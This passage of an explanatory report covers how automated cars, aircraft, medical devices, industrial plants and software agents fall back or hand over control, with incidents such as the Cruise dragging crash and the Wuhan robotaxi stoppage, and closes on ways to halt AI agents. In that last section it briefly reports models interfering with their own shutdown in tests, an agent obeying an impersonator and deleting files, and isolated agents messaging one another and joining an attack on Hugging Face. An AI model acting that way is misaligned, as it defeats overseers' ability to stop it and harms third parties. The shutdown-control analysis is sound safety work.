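UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in level 3 cars, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts its minimal risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure forces it to start sooner. The car then slows down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the limit since a 2022 amendment, a car whose driver does not respond travels about 520 metres before it stops, 360 during the 10 seconds and 160 while braking.

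Braking harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which the regulation allows only when a collision is imminent. If the driver tries to switch the system off during one, the system may delay deactivation until the danger of collision has passed. This small operational exception is easy to defend because it lasts a few seconds and ends once the danger is over.

### Why a minimal risk condition may be unsafe

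A safe state must pose no unreasonable risk, whereas a minimal risk condition only has to be the least risky option available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has lost some of its sensors, and that driving on carries a risk of 20 units, crossing two lanes to the hard shoulder 8, and stopping in its lane 5. Being stopped in the lane is then the minimal risk condition, but it is not a safe state if the highest acceptable risk is 2. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish the two terms for this reason. They add that a car that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, although it may reach a minimal risk condition by luck.

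Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that even a stop on the hard shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, so somebody should end the stop as soon as possible. They found that most earlier work covers only events up to the moment the car stops.

The definition in J3016 also mentions only the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can cause harm without crashing. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such harm. After a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. During a storm there in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road.

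These reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the survey has no figures for stops that went well. Two of its eleven entries describe cars that should have stopped and did not. One car drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop, and others drove through emergency scenes.

### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). She survived with serious injuries.

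Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. They found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, which triggered its programmed response of pulling over. Getting out of traffic is sensible after most minor collisions, but here staying put was far safer, and the software did not detect this. Tandon and colleagues list the crash among stopping incidents, but the dragging happened because the car moved again after its first stop.

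Regulators reacted to the company's conduct as well as to the crash. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The department said that the video Cruise first showed its officials ended with the initial stop, before the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

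### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Tow truck operators spent hours removing cars. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars cleared.

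Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so in principle they could handle one. Outside experts at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote helpers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested two other possible causes: the cars had rejected the advice they received, or Waymo had no good way to manage more requests than its staff could answer.

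Waymo's explanation, published on 23 December, best fits the last guess. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

A small overload is enough to cause long delays. For example, if a team can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour. The next request will then wait seven and a half minutes for an answer that would normally take seconds. Answering requests in order of arrival may not clear the road. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the team may have to free one particular car before the rest can move.

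A car that stops to wait for a confirmation hasn't failed, and it may drive on as soon as the answer arrives. If it does, its stop is not a minimal risk manoeuvre under the ISO standard, and the requirements for such manoeuvres do not apply, even though the car holds up the drivers behind it just as a failed car would.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, said it was looking into the stoppages. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained that police officers and firefighters had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Gioino reports that Waymo has since updated the software. The company had said in December that its cars would receive information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.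 The cars should then send fewer requests, which should reduce the backlog, but this would help little in an emergency that also breaks the connection, such as an earthquake.

### Wuhan

More than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, at about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, which runs hundreds of cars in the city. Police blamed a "system malfunction", based on a preliminary investigation (AP, 2026). This does not identify the specific cause, which could have been a failed server, a faulty software update or many other faults.

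Some of the cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, waited, pressed the SOS button and then got out without help. Others were afraid to leave because their cars were in middle lanes with traffic passing on both sides. Information Age (2026) describes a passenger who was stuck on an overpass among dump trucks for more than 90 minutes and at first could not reach customer service. Gioino reports waits of up to two hours.

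The police reported no injuries. The journalist Zeyi Yang posted a video of a crash and wrote that the stopped cars had caused several crashes on highways. Both accounts can be true, but if they are, it was partly luck that no one was injured.

The number of cars that stopped at once was a bigger part of the failure than the stop itself. A single broken-down car in a middle lane is dangerous, but a rescue crew can reach it in a few minutes. More than 100 at once overload the crews and the telephone lines, and the traffic jam slows the crews down. Designers who assess the minimal risk condition one car at a time miss this. Kröger and Brettin limit their analysis to private cars and note that a fleet may not find enough room on the hard shoulder.

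A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report that Gioino cites. Companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension limited how large the next failure could be but left the cars already on the road in service. Removing them suddenly would have been another mass stoppage.

### Should a stop in lane count?

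J3016 allows a minimal risk condition to be a stop within the car's current path. Smith argues in a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) that this makes the definition circular. A level 4 system is one that can always reach a minimal risk condition. If that condition is whatever the system can manage at the time, any system that reliably comes to a halt is level 4, even if it can only stop where it is. But a car that merely stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of level 3.

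Smith proposes splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best the car can do given all its faults. The expected minimal risk condition is what a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. To meet the expected condition, the car must at least stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents this.

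| What happens | Attainable | Expected | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

In the third case the car should still stop in its lane, because that is the best it can do. The floor only ensures that the stop counts as a failure, so a manufacturer can't lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply or a spare sensor. Smith concedes that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

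There is a serious case for stopping in place rather than pulling over. Stopping needs little more than working brakes, whereas pulling over requires the car to see, plan and steer when it may have lost one of those abilities. Engineers can test such a simple function thoroughly, and other drivers recognise a broken-down car. At low speeds, stopping in place may also be the best option. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition published by Britain's standards body, gives the example of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar (a laser sensor), for which an immediate halt might be right. The Cruise car would have done much less harm if it had stayed where it was.

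The Cruise crash is not evidence against Smith's floor, however. A person under the car is a road condition that prevents pulling over, so the expected minimal risk condition was to remain in the lane. But the floor refers to the real situation, while the car acts on its own estimate of it. A company that trained its software to leave the lane regardless of the risk, to meet the floor, could cause more crashes like this one.

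Simply stopping is much harder to justify on faster roads. Brettin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by several of them, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how fast the driver behind reacted, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe. The second car often hit the first even when the first braked no harder than a human driver would. This result depends on their assumptions about the following driver, but the danger increases with traffic speed.

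Smith's floor therefore seems right as a test of what a manufacturer may call level 4 and as a reason to pay for redundancy, but it would be too crude as an instruction to the car. The better rule is for the car to leave the lane if it can verify that the path is clear, and otherwise to stop, put on its hazard lights and call for help.

### Remote helpers and their limits

Kröger and Brettin describe three options for a remote operator after a car has stopped: leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or let it limp to a better place. Each can go wrong. A limping car may lose its connection on the way or swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers who have got used to the stopped car may not expect it to move.

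To see how hard these decisions are, they listed nearly 30 causes of minimal risk manoeuvres, from flash ice and software errors to passengers who interfere with the controls. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, they worked through five of these as trees of yes-or-no questions. In most branches, the car reached a minimal risk condition safely. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of the traffic rules or its own design limits, and a remote operator would have noticed only by watching continuously. Many branches ended with a partly defective car going back on the road for a while. They did not assign probabilities to the branches, so the exercise shows which situations an operator may face but not how often they would occur.

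Sometimes the operator may have to choose between leaving the car in a dangerous spot and moving it dangerously. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by restricting the operational design domain so that a car does not drive where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road. This restriction applies the stop-safe set to a map, and would probably rule out many bridges, tunnels and elevated roads unless the operator could show that help would arrive very quickly.

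Remote driving has a similar gap. If the connection fails while a remote driver is taking a car through roadworks that it cannot handle by itself, the car has to stop safely there without help. Brettin and colleagues propose that remote operation be possible only where the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. A separate, dedicated system could provide this. The ISO standard, by contrast, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the driving system.

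Under this proposal, a company no longer has to prove that its network will never fail, which nobody can guarantee, because the car can handle the stop that follows a lost connection. The drawback is that remote operators can take over in only some of the places where the driving system can't continue. The proposal is still a concept, illustrated with a worked example but not tested on a vehicle. Its main weakness is that a system must interpret roadworks fairly well to stop safely among them. That should be easier than driving through them, but nobody has yet shown how much easier.

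A simpler method reviewed in the paper is to always keep a clear corridor in front of the car, long enough for it to brake in if the connection fails. This protects whatever is ahead, but traffic behind could still hit the car.

When the network works, delay is a relatively small problem. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test over 5G between two Hungarian cities. The round-trip delay averaged about 30 milliseconds, or 120 milliseconds including the software and the car's controls. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.7 metres in 120 milliseconds. But an average is a poor guide to the worst moments, such as when a power cut also hits the phone masts.

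*FleetAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that uses short messages from the cars to pick out those most likely to need an operator. San Francisco needed requests sorted in this way, although a car's position in a jam matters as well as the difficulty it is having. AVSC (2026), a car industry consortium, has published guidance on how companies should train and assess remote assistants. Training will help them with hard decisions, but there may still be too few of them to handle all the requests.

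### Rules on stopped vehicles

Lawmakers have regulated how driverless vehicles enter a minimal risk condition in much more detail than how they leave it. In the EU, a fully automated vehicle may leave it only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. German rules require the remote operator to check the manoeuvres that the car proposes to resume driving. Switzerland is stricter and allows only a driver on the spot to move a car that cannot leave by itself. Kröger and Brettin, who compare these rules, found no provisions on how to remove a car whose fault persists or what to do with one that has lost only part of its capacity, such as its backup power.

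The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and an official of the forum expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the regulation, No. 185, manufacturers will have to show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", monitor it in service and record safety data. Parties to the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle rules will accept one another's approvals. According to a notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), this excludes parties that declare that they disagree with the regulation or will not apply it. The United States, Canada and China adopted the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

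GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the forum was still changing the rules on fallback shortly before the vote. One proposal from May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with a phrase about fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". Smith had regretted that J3016 might adopt this new term. It is more accurate in one way, since it does not suggest that the remaining risk is small. But stopping in a busy lane also mitigates some risk, so the new term alone does not set the missing minimum safety standard.

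China has issued a mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) lists requirements for testing, for safety management throughout the product's life and for monitoring whether a level 3 driver is ready to take over. None of the listed requirements sets a time limit for clearing a stopped car or limits how many cars may fail together, although slow clearance and simultaneous failures were the two main problems in Wuhan.

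As of May 2026, the United States had only a draft bill and no federal law on the safety of automated vehicles, so states set most of the rules. California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, requires companies from 1 July 2026 to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and fit driverless cars with a two-way voice link, so that a police officer beside the car can talk to someone responsible for it. Emergency officials may also mark an area as closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This should keep working cars away from a fire or a shooting. It would have done little for the cars in Wuhan, which could not move, and a company with hundreds of unanswered requests may struggle to carry out the order in time.

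## Handing control to a person or a backup controller

A stopped car can usually wait for help, even in a bad place, but an aircraft in flight or a patient on an insulin pump can't, so a person or a simpler controller has to take over while the process is still running. This handover can fail even when the automatic system disconnects exactly as designed.

### The stages of a handover

When the fallback is a person, a handover has four stages.

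1. Alert: the system signals that someone has to take over, and ideally why.
2. Understanding: the person works out what the process is doing, what the system was doing about it and what will happen next.
3. Acceptance: the person takes the controls and confirms it.
4. Stabilisation: the person brings the process back to steady conditions.

All four must be finished before the process becomes dangerous. They don't always happen in this order, because people often take the controls before they understand the situation.

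ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, gives more exact terms. A controller is an authorised person or other external agent that acts through control points, which are parts of the system's interface such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement), which can include a confirmation. In the specification, controllers are always outside the AI system, but the terms also fit an AI system handing over a machine it has been running.

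If the AI system disengages before the person engages, nobody controls the machine in between. Having the person engage first avoids this gap, but both may briefly send commands, so the machine needs a rule for which commands to follow. This overlap is usually better than a gap as long as the AI system still works, but it may not be possible after a sudden fault.

ISO/IEC also requires that a controllable system can show its state to the controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A stop button by itself meets only the second condition. The specification counts uncertain states as unsafe, which is sensible for handovers because an operator who has just taken over a steady reactor may do the wrong thing if they can't tell that it is steady.

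### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447 shows that a handover can fail even when it is very quick. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The autopilot, conventional automation rather than AI, disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigators, a co-pilot announced within a few seconds that he had the controls.

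The co-pilot then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Normally the flight computers would have prevented this, but they had switched off that protection when they lost the speed data. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

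The crew lacked information, and some of what they had was misleading. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The captain was on a rest break when the autopilot disconnected, and he returned only after the stall had begun. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. For the first minute, keeping the aircraft level at the same thrust would probably have been enough.

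### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving simulators. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulated automated car on a motorway at 70 mph, sometimes while they read a magazine. From time to time the car asked them to take over, with no emergency and no deadline. When they were only watching the road, their median response time was about 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. When they were reading, the median was about 6.1 seconds and the range about 3 to 21.

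Some of the slow drivers may have taken their time because nothing was at stake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers react faster in urgent situations. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet and faster when they had already been through a takeover. Experiments with a longer average also had a wider spread, so the conditions that slow the typical driver delay the slowest ones even more.

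An average is a poor design limit because a large share of drivers are slower than average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all drivers respond within 5 seconds and that response times follow a log-normal distribution (σ = 0.6), which has a long tail of slow responses. The average is then 6 seconds, but a car that allowed 6 seconds would give 38 percent of drivers too little time. Ten seconds, the minimum in the UN regulation on lane keeping, would still be too short for about 12 percent. Reducing that share to 1 percent would take 20 seconds, in which the car travels more than 700 metres at 130 km/h. No waiting time is long enough for a driver who has fainted, so the car still needs its minimal risk manoeuvre.

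These times also make drivers look faster than they are. The volunteers knew they were in an experiment, and timing usually stopped when they first touched the controls, which may be well before they understood the traffic. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A limit based on the first touch of the wheel therefore covers the acceptance stage but leaves out most of the stabilisation.

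### Losing the skill

Even an alert, well-informed person can do a job badly because an AI system has been helping with it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

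Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off, so the team could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

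The team compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other explanations are possible. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods, although adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

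Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 percent, also lower than the rate before the software arrived. An earlier trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so if only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, you would expect about 34 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit because their comparison groups had already lost some skill. A simpler possibility is that something lowered detection in all examinations that winter. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also barely changed in the examinations without AI.

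A larger study from Norway did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

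| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those before it was introduced. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23 percent, so the study does not rule out a sizeable loss. The software also made no clear difference to these doctors' results while it was on. They may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would have had little effect.

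Pedersen and colleagues offer a different explanation. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be somewhat reassuring after a permanent withdrawal, but much less so in an unexpected outage, when doctors have to work without software they used the day before.

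A Japanese study counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years by doctors who also alternated between rooms with and without AI. They found no decline in the unaided detection rate, and doctors who started with high rates improved. However, doctors could have improved for unrelated reasons over three years, and all the examinations took place at one centre. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors in this study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it (31 against 16), and suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching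 had missed.

The evidence so far makes a short-term loss of skill plausible but does not establish it. No study has yet repeated the Polish design with random assignment, and Budzyń's team called the work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it. In one of those letters, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors naturally practise less of whatever a reliable tool does for them, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets the unaided skill lapse. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. This seems worth doing even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong, since a hospital can't otherwise know how well its doctors work without the AI. It is unknown whether such practice is enough to prevent deskilling. Yuichi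 Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is currently no established solution to the problem.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A backup controller's performance does not decline through lack of practice, as a person's can, and it can take over in a fraction of a second. Run-time assurance depends on this kind of switch from the AI system to a backup. But the backup may calculate a very different command from the AI system's, and a sudden jump in the command can damage equipment or upset the process.

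Engineers avoid the jump by matching the two outputs before they switch, a technique they call bumpless transfer. Many industrial controllers calculate their output as

output = K × error + I,

where the error is the distance from the target, K is a fixed number and I is a correction that the controller has built up over time. Suppose that an AI system holds a cooling valve 62 percent open while a room is 2 °C too warm. The backup has K = 5 and has built up a correction of 30, so it would set the valve to 5 × 2 + 30 = 40 percent. Switching now would close the valve by 22 points while the room is already too warm. If the backup's correction is first set to 62 − 5 × 2 = 52, its output is also 62 percent, and it then adjusts the valve gradually from there.

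Matching is a bad idea if the AI system's output is wrong. If an error or an attack has made the AI system open the wrong valve, a smooth transfer starts the backup with the same mistake. The backup should instead start from the last setting that passed a safety check, even though this may cause a jump in the output.

Another option is to hold the last safe setting. This needs no backup calculation at all, but it ignores everything that happens afterwards, so it is safe only for a limited time:

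holding time = margin to the limit / fastest possible drift.

If the room is 4 °C below its temperature limit and could warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute, the setting can stay fixed for 8 minutes. A person or another controller has to take over before then.

For a longer period the plant can return to fixed rules, such as starting another chiller when the water gets too warm. Such rules usually waste some energy, but operators understand them and have often used them for years. However, the AI system may have moved the plant into conditions that the rules never had to handle. If it has learned to run with most of the chillers off, and a chiller takes ten minutes to start, the correct response under the rules may still come too late. The AI system should therefore keep the plant in the stop-safe set, with the return to fixed rules as the stop manoeuvre.

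### Insulin pumps and anaesthesia

Some medical devices, called physiologic closed-loop devices, measure a patient's condition and adjust the treatment automatically. The most common are insulin pumps for people with diabetes, which use readings from a glucose sensor to set the dose. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar. Stopping insulin is also dangerous, because the pump delivers only fast-acting insulin, which the body soon uses up.

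Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2016, combines two of the methods above. If it loses its sensor readings, it delivers insulin at a fixed rate based on the patient's recent needs for up to 90 minutes. If the readings have not returned by then, it leaves automatic mode and goes back to the patient's programmed rates, and the patient has to make the remaining decisions. Most sensor faults are short, so this delay avoids many unnecessary handovers, including some at night.

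The FDA's regulation on automated insulin controllers requires manufacturers to ensure that treatment remains safe when the connection to the pump or sensor fails and when it returns. One measure it suggests is reverting to a pre-programmed, safe rate. Reconnection can be hazardous because a controller that resumes with old data may not account for insulin the patient has taken in the meantime.

In 2023 the FDA also published broader, non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. It recommends that manufacturers plan fallback modes for faults such as a lost or unreliable sensor signal, and consider how the user will learn of the change and take over.

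Automated anaesthesia has a much shorter holding time. If a device that controls the anaesthetic dose stops, the patient may wake up during the operation. If it continues at the last rate, that rate may become too high within minutes, for instance because the patient is losing blood. A fixed rate can therefore be used only briefly, until an anaesthetist takes over. The anaesthetist is usually in the room, but needs to know at once what dose the patient has been getting and whether it was rising or falling. Without this information, the anaesthetist faces much the same problem as the crew of flight 447.

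### Data centres and industrial plants

Google's data centres provide an early industrial example of a return to fixed rules. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions and chose those that would save the most energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the commands before carrying them out.

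Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the cooling plant would return smoothly to its ordinary rules. The system also discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The designers chose narrower limits than the plant could have tolerated, which reduced the possible savings, but the system still cut cooling energy by about 30 percent on average. All of this comes from the companies' own account, which describes the safeguards but doesn't show how well they worked in real failures. Cooling is also a fairly forgiving use, because a data centre takes time to heat up and the old rules had run the plant before.

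Governments now recommend similar precautions for critical infrastructure. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers the computers that run physical processes such as dams, water treatment and traffic control. It advises operators to ensure that every process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds for reverting, such as a minimum level of performance for the AI system, and plan how to bypass or replace the system.

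CISA leaves the thresholds to each operator, which is reasonable because dams and traffic lights differ so much. It advises operators to sign contracts that specify when AI features can be switched off and give them control over this. It also advises them to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, since a fallback that needs the same connection as the AI system could fail along with it. According to the guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

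CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training to maintain these skills, including practice checking the AI's output against other sources, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors and the operators' own senses. This prepares staff for the understanding stage of a handover as well as the manual work.

The guidance also recommends keeping people involved in decisions, partly because this keeps them trained for an emergency. Involvement does this only if they keep doing the work themselves. The Polish doctors held the instrument and made every decision throughout, and their detection without AI may still have worsened. An operator who mostly approves an AI system's recommendations gets even less practice, so a plant that relies on manual control needs regular shifts or drills with the AI system off.

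## Stopping software agents and trading systems in the middle of a task

A software agent's work consists largely of requests to other companies' computers, and after a sudden stop the operator may not know which requests took effect. When an AI system stops controlling a cooling plant, the operator can read the temperature and carry on from there, but with a software agent there is often no comparable reading.

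### What an agent consists of while it runs

The program that carries out a language model's requests works in a loop. It sends the model a record of the task so far, carries out any request in the reply and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model's reply indicates that the task is done or the program reaches a limit.

These parts usually run on different companies' machines. An agent that pays a firm's suppliers might have its program on a rented cloud server, its model in the model provider's data centre and its payment tool at a bank. The agent may also have started jobs that no longer depend on the loop, such as payments scheduled for Friday.

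### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent.

| Place | What stops | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | New instructions from the model | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Tool interfaces | Access to a particular tool or service | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
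| The program's server | This copy of the program | The model, which still serves everyone else; the program may also start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | All answers from the model | The program, along with tool requests it has already sent | Model provider |
| Processors | Access to the chips that run the model | Chips that someone has already bought | Chip maker or regulator |
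| Power supply | All equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | Electricity company or data centre |

A provider can block a model's output for a single customer, but shutting down the model's servers cuts off everyone who relies on them. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that the operator needs afterwards. Control over processors is still mostly a proposal. Perez cites designs for chips that would stop working unless someone regularly renewed a licence, but today's export controls only limit who can acquire advanced chips.

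Perez points out that the list is not a shutdown sequence. The best order depends on what has gone wrong. If a payment agent has an ordinary fault, it makes sense to block new payments at the tool interface first. The program can then record the responses to requests it has already sent and exit. Stopping the model first would be worse, because the program might still have twenty payment requests queued. If the agent itself may be dangerous, the operator should cut off its credentials, network and server at the same time and accept an untidy record. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, so an emergency stop has to work without the agent's cooperation.

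Another weakness of sending a stop command as an ordinary message is that the agent may obey the wrong person. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had adopted the owner's display name.

Perez also mentions a place the list omits, the channel agents use to communicate with one another. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Halting one agent would have left hundreds running. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could halt them.

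### Emergency controls

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of this general kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately at any time. Killing the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect the agent from its model. Restricting network access helps if the program looks for another route, and disconnecting the model leaves a restarted copy unable to choose its next action.

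These controls depend on preparation. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, with credentials that expire as soon as is practical. A proxy, a server between the agent and outside services, can add the credentials to each request so that the agent never holds them. An operator can then close the proxy to one agent without locking out employees who use the same services. Organisations should protect logs against alteration, and may want to run agents only in office hours until they have shown that the controls work. In earlier guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC told teams to decide before deployment who can stop an agent.

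An abrupt shutdown is a poor way to stop an agent whose only fault is paying invoices in the wrong order. The operator needs a controlled stop instead, and the software has to support one.

### Software that survives a stop

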